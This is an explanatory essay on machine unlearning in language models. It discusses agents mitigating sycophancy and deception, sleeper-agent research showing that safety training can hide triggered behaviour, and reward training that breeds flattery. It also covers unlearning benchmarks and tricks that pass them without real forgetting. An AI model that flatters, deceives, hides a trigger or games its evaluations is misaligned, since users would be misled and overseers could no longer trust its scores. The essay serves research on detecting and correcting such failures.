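In August 2026, Anthropic reported a much larger experiment on conduct. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, compliance with jailbreaks and power seeking. The agents worked on open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received the model's scores and tried again. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours.

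Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score it closed. They averaged the results over several benchmarks in a way that made the total zero if a method failed on any one. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap, and the best for sycophancy closed 26.4%. Anthropic gives 85% for deception in its own summary, against 20% for human researchers. The comparison with people is weak, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

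Anthropic did not present the study as one of unlearning, although the agents' initial survey of the literature covered unlearning methods. Across all ten failures the agents proposed 1,601 methods, and none of the categories in the published breakdown involves finding and deleting the data that taught a failure. Several do overlap with the methods that researchers call unlearning:

- 56% mainly used ordinary fine-tuning on wanted replies, much like training on replacement answers.
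- 28% mainly used preference training.
- 24% used steering.
- 19% included an *unlikelihood* term, which lowers the probability of unwanted words. This is the closest to gradient ascent and NPO.

The last two were additions to a main training method, and a single method could use both. Also, 63% had some protection for general ability, which serves the same purpose as a retain term.

The sycophancy runs suggest which parts of the methods mattered. When agents could use only ordinary fine-tuning, their best methods closed 4.5% of the gap if they could use any data and 6.0% if they could use only public data. This rose to 18.7% when they could train the model to match the full word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. The best unrestricted method closed 26.4% of the gap with a similar approach, but first steered the copy away from sycophancy. That steering could be called a form of erasure,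 but it only made the copy a better teacher, and the final model learned by imitating it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact differences may change if the runs are repeated.

On deception, the agents ran into the same problem as Tang and Khanna. According to the write-up of the winning method, teaching a model to ignore manipulative text could teach it to ignore any added text, including legitimate instructions. The agent therefore trained the model on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. The model had to correct the statement if it was false and carry on normally if it was true. The agent also trained the model on ordinary formatting instructions that it was supposed to obey.

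The improvements carried over to new tests. For all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced almost every failure in conversations where another model improvised new scenarios. Methods developed against a single benchmark did not generalise in this way.

Scores for following instructions also fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops passed the study's check on general ability because it could detect only declines larger than about 11 to 13 points. A separate run tried to fix ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring version reached 48 but refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check scored under 22.

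Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a far more capable model. They trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples prepared by Claude Sonnet 5. It scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the released model. The early version hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training, so the approach is better described here as an efficient substitute for part of that training than as a way of removing something from a finished model.

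### Unlearning or safety training?

The best argument for calling such work unlearning is the definition from Triantafillou and colleagues, which requires a method to generalise beyond its forget set. The ripple effect and the tests without a system prompt fit that definition. Calling the work unlearning also encourages useful testing habits. Tang and Khanna point out that researchers judge unlearning by whether the target has gone, whether everything else remains and whether the removal survives an attack. They found context blindness by checking whether everything else remained.

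Yoon and colleagues would call this alignment or suppression, because no particular training data had to be removed. Even the broader definition of unlearning requires a reference model that never trained on the behaviour. None of these experiments on sycophancy or deception included one, and it would be extremely hard to build one for flattery, which appears throughout the pretraining text.

A change in conduct could still justify a separate name if it went deeper than safety training usually does. The evidence is mixed. The effect of distillation mostly lasted when Tang and Khanna trained R1 and QwQ further on the models' own honest answers to related questions. Similarly harmless fine-tuning can weaken ordinary safety training, but this comparison relies on separate experiments.

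Only ten training steps on deceptive replies raised PACT's rate of flagged answers from 6.8% to 78.6% on R1 and from 2.9% to 59.3% on QwQ. After ten such steps, the original models caved on only 31% and 44% of the questions where they had previously held firm. Those questions were presumably harder to corrupt, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it suggests that the old habit remained and could be revived. Hidden triggers are another reason for caution, since Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training could teach a model to hide a triggered behaviour instead of losing it.

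On this evidence, most successful changes in conduct suppress a behaviour, largely through ordinary training on better replies. The support company could reasonably use such training to address complaint (b). If it tested the result on new conversations, it could tell users that the assistant now flatters them less, but it would still have no good grounds for saying that the assistant had unlearned how to flatter.

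## Why is it hard to turn a goal into a list of things to forget?

The support company can tell an engineer to stop the flattery, but an unlearning method needs two sets of examples and a loss function. Somebody has to turn the complaint into a written rule, choose examples that illustrate the rule, and pick a loss function that moves the model away from those examples. Each step leaves out part of what the users wanted, and later steps can't recover it. Bogen and colleagues see no obvious or appropriate way to translate such open-ended aims into concrete tasks for an algorithm.

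### From a complaint to a loss

The company might begin with the rule "Do not praise a user's work more than it deserves." The complaint was also that the assistant gives up correct answers when someone objects, so the company needs a second rule for that. The first rule also relies on a standard for what work deserves without defining it, and an investor and a teacher would judge the same business plan differently.

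The company then collects 50 flattering replies from the complaints as examples. The replies alone don't show whether a plan deserves the praise, because "This is brilliant" reads the same whether the plan is good or bad. The engineer can keep each plan in the prompt, but a model that can't tell strong plans from weak ones can't learn to praise only the strong ones.

The loss knows even less about the rule. It works with the probability of a reply, which is the product of the probabilities of its words:

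p(reply) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) · …

Suppose a reply in the forget set begins "Wow, what a brilliant plan". Training can make the whole reply 100 times less probable just by making "Wow" 100 times less probable as an opening. NPO, with its constant b set to 1, then barely lowers the reply's probability any further, but the model may still be just as likely to write "What a brilliant plan". In their survey, Xu and colleagues cite evidence that a few tokens, the word pieces a model processes, can account for apparent success at unlearning.

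The engineer must also set λ, the weight on the retain loss, which determines how much ordinary helpfulness the company will give up for less flattery. The engineer can't get this number from the users' complaints.

### Fifty replies and seven readings

Suppose that in each of the 50 conversations the user presents a weak plan containing a false claim, such as that the business has no competitors, and the assistant warmly praises the plan and accepts the claim. The replies fit at least three descriptions. Each description calls for a different retain set, and unlearning based on it produces a different assistant.

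| Reading of the 50 replies | What the retain set must protect | The assistant that results |
|---|---|---|
| It praises bad work | Warmth, praise for good work, agreement with users who are right | Criticises weak plans kindly, but may still give way to a false claim |
| It agrees with false claims | Warmth, agreement with correct claims, opinions on plans without factual errors | Corrects mistakes, but may still call a weak plan brilliant |
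| It is warm | Accurate replies in a neutral tone | Sounds cold, and may still endorse a weak plan |

Tang and Khanna produced something like the second assistant when they used NPO on QwQ-32B. The model mostly stopped confirming users' false beliefs but often kept its gushing tone.

The readings can also combine, as in "warmly praises bad work". If every example shares three features, there are 2³ − 1 = 7 possible readings: each feature alone, each pair, and all three together. With ten shared features there are 1,023, and real replies share many more, including length, exclamation marks and the subject of business. Collecting 500 more replies of the same kind would not rule out any of these readings. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their definition of unlearning, where they say that a partial forget set doesn't uniquely specify a behaviour.

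Retain examples can rule out readings that are too broad, but not ones that are too narrow. Once the retain set includes warm, honest replies, "it is warm" no longer fits. But a method that removed only "warm praise for bad plans containing false claims" would leave every retain example untouched. To exclude that narrow reading, the company needs more varied forget examples. One flat-toned reply that praises a weak plan without making a false claim would eliminate six of the seven readings, leaving only "it praises bad work". In practice, a training method would give one odd example among 51 very little weight, so the company would need a fair number of such replies.

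Triantafillou and colleagues list open questions about this problem, including how large a forget set must be relative to all the examples of a behaviour, and when it is better to find more examples than to rely on the method to generalise. They also reconsider the experiments in which NPO removed an answer about an invented author but left close paraphrases. Leaving the paraphrases is a failure if the developer wanted to remove the information in the answer, but it may not be if the developer wanted only to undo training on that one text.

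### Facts that imply other facts

A single fact looks like a much easier target than flattery. Yoon and colleagues show otherwise with the request to forget that Paris is the capital of France. Consider three statements:

1. Paris is the capital of France.
2. The Eiffel Tower is in Paris.
3. The Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

Any two of these statements imply the third. If a developer removes only the first, the model can still infer it from the other two, so the developer must also remove one of those, which nobody requested. The same choice arises for the Louvre, Notre-Dame and every other landmark. With ten landmarks there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smallest sets of extra deletions, and the request doesn't specify which to use. Most developers would probably keep the addresses and remove the statements about the capital. That rule is sensible, but it is the developer's own, and it doesn't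 settle whether to remove the fact that the French president and parliament sit in Paris.

Researchers in knowledge editing usually require less. Triantafillou and colleagues explain that an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location should also hold when someone rewords the question. Paraphrases are limited to wordings with the same meaning, but there is no natural point at which to stop following a fact's implications. Some researchers use a *knowledge graph*, a network of linked facts, to calculate how far a deletion should spread. Yoon and colleagues object that somebody still has to decide how many links to follow, and the training data doesn't determine that number.

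### Where a person or a character ends

Yoon and colleagues use "forget Stephen King" as an example of an underspecified request. It could concern the novelist's life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the films based on them. The choice of retain set would implicitly determine the request's scope. If the set included film reviews, the model would keep many of the plots, which it might otherwise lose.

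Even when a private person asks to have her own photographs removed, it is unclear which ones the request covers. Bogen and colleagues ask whether it covers only pictures of her alone, family pictures as well, or every picture in which she appears in the background. If only the pictures of her alone are removed, many images of her stay in the training data. The broadest reading would also remove pictures of relatives and strangers who made no request.

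Copyright law makes it even harder to specify what a model should forget about a fictional character. Removing every picture of Spiderman misses the Halloween costumes described earlier, so the company might instead try to block any output that infringes. But United States courts ask whether a work is "substantially similar" to the original in its expression, and Bogen and colleagues stress that no formula captures this test. Copying a colour scheme may matter for one work but not for another. Training a model to avoid one picture of Mickey Mouse may therefore do nothing about a different picture of him, and a broader target could also remove other cartoon mice.

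### Harm from harmless parts

Dangerous knowledge raises a different problem, because much of it consists of facts that are safe and useful by themselves. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that a model can rebuild a capability after unlearning by recombining the harmless knowledge it has kept. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a high-school chemistry course, which contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. Few people would accept a model that had lost all of high-school chemistry. (A formula also falls well short of a method for making anything.)

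Suppose a harmful task requires facts A, B and C, all of which have ordinary uses. Removing any one of them blocks that route to the task, so a developer would choose the one legitimate users would miss least. But if facts D and E together provide a second route, the removal achieves little. Barez and colleagues warn that a model that has lost one route might find another. The developer would have to know every route to choose the deletions well, and a list of all the routes would be dangerous.

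Whether an answer is harmful also depends on who asks. In one case described by Bogen and colleagues, a user already has nearly everything needed to do harm and lacks a single ordinary detail, which the model supplies. The same answer would be harmless for almost anyone else. A label on a training text can't record who will ask about it later. This is partly why Barez and colleagues consider privacy requests the most promising use of unlearning, since these requests concern data points that someone can identify, while controlling capabilities does not.

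### How WMDP chose its target

The WMDP benchmark is probably the most influential attempt to turn a goal of this kind into a loss function. Li and colleagues wanted language models to be less useful to people planning biological, chemical or computer attacks. They spent more than $200,000 on the questions alone, and their choices show how a target changes as it is turned into a loss function.

They began with *threat models*, which describe the stages an attacker would go through and where a language model might help. Academics and technical consultants then wrote four-choice questions about each stage, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

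Li and colleagues could not put the most dangerous knowledge in a public test, because publishing it would help attackers, so their benchmark tests related knowledge instead. They sorted knowledge into three levels: general science, which was to stay in the model; the most hazardous information, which was to stay out of the benchmark; and a level between, which supplied the questions. These questions cover knowledge that comes before the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms part of it. Experts then flagged any question that still seemed too sensitive, and outside lawyers helped check the rest against export rules.

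Li and colleagues also favoured removing knowledge useful mainly for attack, since removing defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety procedures, would harm the people they hoped to protect. The two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate. One keyword that guided their early method was "penetration testing", security professionals' term for breaking into a client's system, with permission, to find its weaknesses.

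They trained on related biology papers and GitHub passages instead of the questions, because they wanted a method that could generalise from limited samples to a whole field. They left chemistry out of the unlearning experiments because they weren't sure the reduction in risk would justify the loss of general ability.

The table gives the results for CUT, the early form of RMU, and for three older methods. LLMU is the method of Yao and colleagues. Random guessing would give a score of about 25% on the first three tests.

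| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous computer security | General knowledge (MMLU) | Conversation (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| with LLMU | 59.5% | 38.2% | 45.2% | 1.00 |
| with SCRUB | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% | 7.09 |
| with Selective Synaptic Dampening | 55.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% | 5.48 |
| with CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% | 7.65 |
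| with CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% | 7.11 |

Guessing makes these scores look higher than they are. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy a is k + (1 − k)/4, so

k = (a − 0.25) / 0.75

By this estimate, CUT reduced the share of biology answers that Zephyr could produce from 54% to about 6%, and the share for computer security from 24% to zero. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which had worked against the backdoor in image classifiers, did badly here. It lowered the MMLU score by 17 points and the hazardous biology score by only 10, perhaps because knowledge of biology isn't concentrated in a few parameters as the backdoor was.

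CUT lowered the average MMLU score by only 1.5 points, but scores dropped sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the target. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if they all counted equally, a fall of 30 points in two of them would lower the average by only about one point. A virology student or a network administrator might use the model mainly for one of those two subjects.

Li and colleagues tested whether their substitute target was a good proxy for the real one. They had removed 122 biology questions from the benchmark as too sensitive and kept them as a private test. Before and after unlearning, both models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. This is good evidence that unlearning also affected dangerous knowledge outside the benchmark. It is weaker evidence about actual misuse, because the private questions came from the same writers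 and had the same format. Xu and colleagues note that WMDP measures answers to questions about hazards, not harmful action. Bogen and colleagues add that multiple-choice questions can't show what happens when a user supplies some of the missing information.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses the WMDP texts as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set, as Li and colleagues did in 2024. The paper's new method, UUE, scored lower than RMU on both hazardous subjects with two models, and slightly higher on MMLU. Such comparisons show real progress on the task Li and colleagues defined, but they don't show whether that was the right task.

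### Conduct learned from reward

Some behaviour can't be traced to a definite set of examples to forget, even with unlimited time. Many developers train assistants partly by *reward*. The assistant writes replies, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scoring model is trained on people's comparisons of pairs of replies. Barez and colleagues describe the familiar result that assistants learn to write needlessly long answers because people tend to prefer the longer of two. Assistants can learn this without anyone writing an example that teaches it.

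Flattery could arise in the same way. In an invented case, reviewers at the support company compare 10,000 pairs of equally accurate replies, one flattering and one plain, and prefer the flattering one 6,000 times. The standard way of converting such votes into scores gives flattery an advantage of

Δ = ln(6,000 / 4,000) ≈ 0.41

Training then balances this reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the optimal balance multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by e^(Δ/β), which is about 58 when β = 0.1. An assistant that flattered users in 10% of replies would then do so in about 86%, even though the reviewers only mildly preferred flattery.

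None of the 10,000 judgements stands out as belonging in the forget set, because each correctly records which reply a reviewer preferred. If the company deleted any 2,000 of the 6,000 votes for flattery and repeated the training, the votes would tie and the reward for flattery would disappear. But it has no reason to choose one group of 2,000 over another. The habit comes from the balance of the votes and how strongly the training acted on that balance, so the company can't single out particular rows as "the data that taught the assistant to flatter".

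Barez and colleagues argue more generally that a model's values emerge from its broader knowledge and capabilities, so removing selected knowledge can't reliably correct them. The experiments on conduct in the last section are consistent with this, because the most successful methods trained models on better replies. But Barez and colleagues do suggest that if a misaligned model might exploit what it knows about its own training, developers could try to remove that knowledge instead of targeting the conduct itself. Such facts are easier to list than bad intentions, though an assistant needs some of them to tell users honestly what it is and what it can't do.

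### Better ways to build the sets

Since 2025 researchers have put more effort into specifying the target. Some have built tests that expose a badly drawn boundary between what to forget and what to keep. Xu and colleagues describe DUSK, a benchmark of overlapping documents in which a good method should remove information found only in the texts to be forgotten and preserve information that also appears in texts to be kept. KnowUnDo pairs items to forget with items to retain to catch methods that remove too much. ORT varies how a request expresses the target. Another check is whether the model had learned the target information before unlearning. If it had not, its failure to answer will look like successful forgetting.

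*Distributional unlearning*, which Allouah and colleagues proposed in 2026, asks the developer to describe two whole populations of text instead of two lists. As Triantafillou and colleagues summarise it, p₁ is the population to remove, p₂ is the one to preserve, and the aim is to construct a new population of data q that is far from p₁ and close to p₂. With d for the distance between populations, this could be written as

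d(q, p₁) ≥ a and d(q, p₂) ≤ b

This makes the conflict between the two aims measurable. For any ordinary measure of distance, q can't be further from p₁ than b + d(p₁, p₂). Suppose distances run from 0 to 1, and flattering replies and kind, honest ones overlap by 70%, which puts them 0.3 apart. If the company keeps q within 0.1 of the kind replies, q can be at most 0.4 from the flattering ones. The developer still has to supply samples of both populations, so the problem of the 50 replies also arises here.

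Other work concentrates on the retain set. As with WMDP, the texts most likely to protect virology also interfere with the forgetting. ReGLU, a method in Xu and colleagues' survey, compares the model's internal activations on the forget and retain sets and keeps its updates away from the directions that matter for the retain set. Combined with gradient difference, it lowered Zephyr's average score on the two WMDP subjects to 35.1%, compared with 38.1% for another method, VILA, and kept at least 95% of the MMLU score. ReGLU improves on similar methods but not on all earlier ones, since CUT had reached an average of 27.1% on the same model in its own experiments. ReGLU also depends on texts that properly represent what the developer wants to keep.

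A developer could instead widen the forget set automatically by adding whatever resembles it, but this requires a definition of resemblance. Xu and colleagues, in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, call defining it a long-standing difficulty. They treat examples in the same cluster as similar. In their set of handwritten digits, most pairs within a cluster had a cosine similarity below 0.8, so a cut-off of 0.8 would have missed them. Their language models could still give fairly good answers to new questions that resembled the deleted ones. Adding techniques from robustness training, which aims to make a model less sensitive to small changes, consistently improved the results, but it doesn't settle how similar an example must be to belong in the forget set.

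Language models can also write the forget set. One approach in Xu and colleagues' survey has a model write textbooks on the unwanted subject, so experts don't have to collect texts. Another, BiForget, generates the examples with the model that will forget them, and its evaluation covers their relevance, diversity and quality, and the resources needed to produce them. This could help the support company, which has only 50 replies. But if the model asked to write flattery confuses it with warmth, the forget set will include replies that are merely warm. Xu and colleagues say that generated sets still need checking for what the model knew, what the two sets share and what should remain.

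### Who chooses, and whether a rough target is good enough

According to Xu and colleagues, a removal request can involve three roles: someone asks, someone with authority approves, and an operator carries it out. The request to remove the former customer's conversations defines most of the target. The users who complained about flattery made a vague request, so the company writes the rule, picks the examples and sets λ. Customers who enjoy a friendly assistant have no say unless the company consults them. For WMDP, a small group of researchers and consultants decided which knowledge the public should lose access to. Developers who reuse the benchmark adopt those decisions, perhaps without examining them.

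An imperfect target can still be useful. Yoon and colleagues would not call it unlearning to keep a system from disclosing something, but they agree that doing so is valuable and often sufficient. Bogen and colleagues suggest that judges and regulators ask whether a developer took reasonable steps instead of demanding perfect results. If the company's training reduced flattery by three-quarters in new conversations, most users would be better off, even if they disagreed about which borderline cases counted as flattery.

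The argument is weaker for rare but severe harms. If a determined person can manage with a quarter of the dangerous knowledge, removing the other three-quarters doesn't prevent three-quarters of the attacks. Li and colleagues therefore present unlearning as one safeguard alongside others, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. They also propose giving the unlearned model to the public and the full one to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. A rough target then does less damage, because the people who most need the lost knowledge can still get it, but somebody has to decide whom to approve.

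The support company doesn't need two versions of its assistant. It can let others challenge its choice by publishing the rule with a dozen borderline conversations, and by deciding before the test how much flattery may remain and how much usefulness it is willing to lose.

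## What should an unlearned model be compared with?

The former customer asked for an assistant that had never trained on her forty conversations, so the unlearned model should be compared with the retrained reference. That reference would get some questions about her right and others wrong, regardless of what the company prefers. The complaint about flattery requires someone to set a standard of behaviour, and the company can choose how much flattery to tolerate based on what its users want.

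### One set of answers, two rankings

Suppose testers put the same 100 questions about a forget set to four models. The figures are invented.

| Model | Correct answers | Distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 50 points |
| Retrained reference | 40% | 0 points |
| Model that refuses every question | 0% | 40 points |
| Model from another method | 42% | 2 points |

The reference gets 40 answers right without the forget set because it can guess some and has learned others from the remaining data. If the aim is to keep the answers from users, the refusing model does best and even the reference does badly. The 42% model does best if the aim is to delete data, and the refusing model is then almost as far from the reference as the original model is.

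The two rankings are easy to confuse. *SoK* defines unlearning as bringing a model's outputs as close as possible to a retrained model's, then infers that the unlearned model should reveal as little as possible about the forget set. In the example, the 42% model fits the definition better, but the refusing model fits the inference better.

Models with similar average scores can also differ greatly in which questions they get right. If the 42% model and the 40% reference were right on entirely different questions, one would be right and the other wrong on 82 of the 100. Scores can also differ by chance, so two retraining runs on the same data might score 40% and 43%. A careful comparison therefore includes results on individual questions and the variation among retrained models.

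Nobody can realistically build such a reference for flattery. The company could instead require the assistant to call no more than 5% of weak plans brilliant while still praising at least 90% of strong ones. It would still be useful to compare the changed assistant with the original to check for side effects, such as worse answers about refunds.

### How the main scores work

*ROUGE-L* measures how much a reply overlaps with the correct answer, using the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both, allowing gaps. *Recall* is the length of this series divided by the length of the correct answer, and *precision* is its length divided by the length of the reply. The *F1* score is the harmonic mean of the two.

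Word overlap is a crude guide to meaning. The paper that introduced the TOFU benchmark (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) includes this answer about an invented author: "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." If a model replaces "Historical Fiction" with "Romance", its answer is wrong but still matches eight of the ten words, for a recall of 0.8. The correct answer "She writes historical novels" matches only two, for a recall of 0.2.

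A model that has never seen the data doesn't score zero on ROUGE either, because its replies can earn points by repeating words from the question. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on samples from TOFU before it had trained on any of the authors, and 0.98 afterwards. A model that scores near zero after unlearning is therefore more likely to be refusing or producing gibberish than to have returned to ignorance. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) uses ROUGE more sensibly, by checking how close each unlearned model's score is to the retrained model's. On TOFU's two larger forget sets, rival methods scored far below the retrained model because most of their replies were nonsense.

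The *truth ratio* uses the probabilities of several answers instead of a single reply:

R = average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) ÷ P(right answer | question)^(1/length)

Raising each probability to the power of 1/length gives an average per word piece, so long answers don't lose out. The right answer here is a paraphrase, since fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the exact wording. The five wrong answers keep its sentence pattern but change the fact. If the right answer averages 0.5 per word piece and the wrong ones 0.1, R is 0.2 and the model clearly favours the truth. If they all average 0.3, R is 1 and the model has no preference. (Yoon and colleagues describe the ratio the other way up, so it is worth checking which version a paper uses.)

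TOFU's measure of *forget quality* compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the reference. For each model, let F(x) be the share of forget-set questions with a ratio of x or less. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max |F_unlearned(x) − F_reference(x)|

Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as D if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. For Llama-2-7B trained with and without TOFU's largest forget set, it was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the test easily distinguishes the two models.

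However, the p-value depends on the number of questions, so it doesn't measure how far apart two models are. By the usual approximation, a gap of up to about 0.30 passes the 0.05 threshold with the 40 questions in TOFU's smallest forget set, but the limit falls to about 0.10 with the 400 questions in its largest. The test also pools all the questions, so it could miss that two models remember different authors.

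*Membership inference* means trying to work out whether a text was in the training data. Most versions rely on the model's loss, since a model usually gives its training texts a higher probability, and so a lower loss, than new ones. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that looks at the least probable word pieces in each text. Its AUC is the chance that a random text from the forget set has a higher loss on those word pieces than a random text the model never trained on. At 0.5, the test can't distinguish the two groups. Before unlearning, the AUC was close to 0.

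Unlearning can leave the AUC too low, or push it so high that the deleted texts stand out because they are unnaturally surprising. Either result gives away that they were in the training data. Lee and colleagues therefore measure leakage relative to the reference:

PrivLeak = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_reference) / AUC_reference

A result between −5% and 5% counts as a pass, which means only that this test found no trace. Dividing by the reference's AUC corrects for differences between the two groups of texts that training did not cause. For news articles, the reference's AUC was 0.47.

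*Utility* scores measure what the model can still do. TOFU computes answer probability, ROUGE and a rescaled truth ratio for each of three groups (retained authors, real authors and general facts), then takes the harmonic mean of the nine numbers. If eight of the numbers were 0.9 and the ninth 0.05, the ordinary average would be 0.81 but the harmonic mean only 0.31.

The choice of test questions affects the result. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove 5% of the fictitious authors, ROUGE fell sharply on questions about the retained authors, less on questions about real authors and hardly at all on general facts. A utility test of general facts alone would have missed most of the damage.

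### What TOFU, MUSE and RWKU test

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. Of the three benchmarks, TOFU comes closest to testing data deletion, because it mainly measures forgetting by how close a model is to a retrained reference. The facts about its invented authors have to be hard to guess. In an early version, GPT-4 gave most authors birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". Maini and colleagues therefore fixed details such as birthplace and genre in advance and supplied words from real book titles.

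None of the four methods tested reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the smallest forget set, even with twice the usual training. On the larger sets, some models scored well but were no longer usable. When asked about one author's next project, a model mentioned a "Marais Marauders series" and then repeated the word "running". Later methods have done much better, and *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reports a forget quality of 0.99 on the smallest set. That is close to the maximum, but the test uses only 40 questions to detect a difference.

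Maini and colleagues deliberately left out changes in behaviour, which they consider part of alignment. A high TOFU score is therefore not evidence that a method could stop an assistant from flattering people.

MUSE uses longer and more realistic texts. Its news collection contains BBC articles published after August 2023, too late for Llama-2-7B to have seen them in pretraining. Its other collection uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and pages from a fan wiki as the retain set. For each collection, MUSE fine-tunes one model on all the texts and a reference model on the retain set alone.

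They test three things that the data's owner might want: that the model doesn't continue passages word for word, doesn't answer questions about them, and doesn't reveal that it trained on them. For the operator, they test whether the model stays useful, even after large removals or several requests in a row. The table shows some of their results for the news articles. The scores for the first two tests and for usefulness are ROUGE scores out of 100.

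| Model | Continues passages | Answers forget-set questions | PrivLeak | Usefulness on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| NPO with a retain term | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8% | 55.8 |

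Gradient ascent destroyed the model, though its scores look perfect if lower is better for passages and questions. It also nearly passed the privacy test, probably because a ruined model assigns low probability to every text. Gradient difference resembles the 42% model in the invented example. It came within about two points of the reference on forget-set questions, but it failed the privacy test badly and the model lost half its usefulness. Task arithmetic changed almost nothing, so the model stayed useful.

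Usefulness also fell as the forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million word pieces, and when Lee and colleagues made four removals one after another. A company with regular deletion requests would need to test a method over a whole series of removals, because a method that works once may fail when repeated.

Yoon and colleagues point out that MUSE uses its reference inconsistently. The privacy score measures closeness to the reference, but on the passage and question scores, lower counts as better, even below the reference's own score. Those two scores mostly test whether the model withholds the material.

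*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can remove knowledge that a model already has. The targets are 200 famous people, removed one at a time or in groups, and the method is given only a name and a short description of each. The benchmark provides no texts to forget or retain, so in the paper's experiments the original model wrote passages about each person to serve as the forget set. There are 13,131 test questions about the targets. More than half are adversarial; for example, some are in another language or include an instruction to play an expert. Another 11,379 questions test neighbouring knowledge. After Stephen King is removed, the model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

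Different kinds of questions can expose different failures in an unlearned model. Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to respond that it didn't know the answers, which cut its score on ordinary questions about the target subjects from 76.4 to 13.4. It still scored 72.7 on fill-in-the-blank sentences, compared with 85.9 before, so most of the information could still be extracted. It also refused too many ordinary questions about neighbouring subjects, where its score fell from 85.3 to 45.6.

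RWKU has no retrained reference, and building one would mean repeating the pretraining without any text that mentions the person. Yoon and colleagues therefore regard it as a test of how robustly a method suppresses knowledge. Its membership inference test fits this reading, because a higher loss on texts about the person counts as better, with no upper limit. Gradient ascent on Wikipedia passages raised this loss from about 227 to 1,641, which is an excellent result by that rule. In a test of data deletion, such a jump should be grounds for suspicion, because a model that had never seen the passages would be unlikely to have such a high loss on them.

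### How to pass without forgetting

Benchmarks usually use separate questions to test the knowledge a model should lose and the knowledge it should keep. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* that this lets a method succeed by distinguishing the two kinds of question. They surveyed 72 papers from 2024 and found that 82% used this design and 31% used TOFU or WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge.

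To test the idea, Thaker and colleagues joined two TOFU questions into one prompt, one about a deleted author and one about a retained author. A retrained model answered the first incorrectly and the second correctly. A model trained to refuse replied only that it wasn't sure it could help. ECO, a method that classifies each prompt before the model answers, misclassified the prompt as harmless, and the model answered both questions correctly. Over many such pairs, both methods did much worse on the retained questions than when those questions were asked alone. Gradient ascent's score hardly changed, but it was lower to begin with.

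A similarly small change altered the results of the tests around WMDP. Thaker and colleagues took ordinary multiple-choice questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", which should make no difference to anyone who knows the answer. The original model generally did slightly better on the changed questions, but the accuracy of the model treated with RMU fell by about 28% across all subjects, to little better than guessing. A virology student with no skill in attacking models could easily write such a question.

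Their simplest method needs no training. A filter replaces the reply with an apology if the question or reply contains the full name of a deleted author. It blocked every question in TOFU's two smaller forget sets and 99.7% in the largest, and it didn't affect any retained questions. The one question it missed contained only an author's surname. The support company could filter its former customer's name and get equally good results, but her forty conversations would still be in the parameters.

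This filter doesn't score well on TOFU's own measure, forget quality, which needs probabilities that the filter reduces to zero. The loophole comes partly from how people use the benchmark. It appears when researchers drop the reference and count missing answers instead, as Yoon and colleagues report that several later papers using TOFU have done.

A method can exploit a test by accident, as ECO did on WMDP. The test software added a line naming each question's subject, and the names of the ordinary subjects tended to include the word "college". With that line, ECO's classifier appeared to separate hazardous from ordinary questions perfectly. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance.

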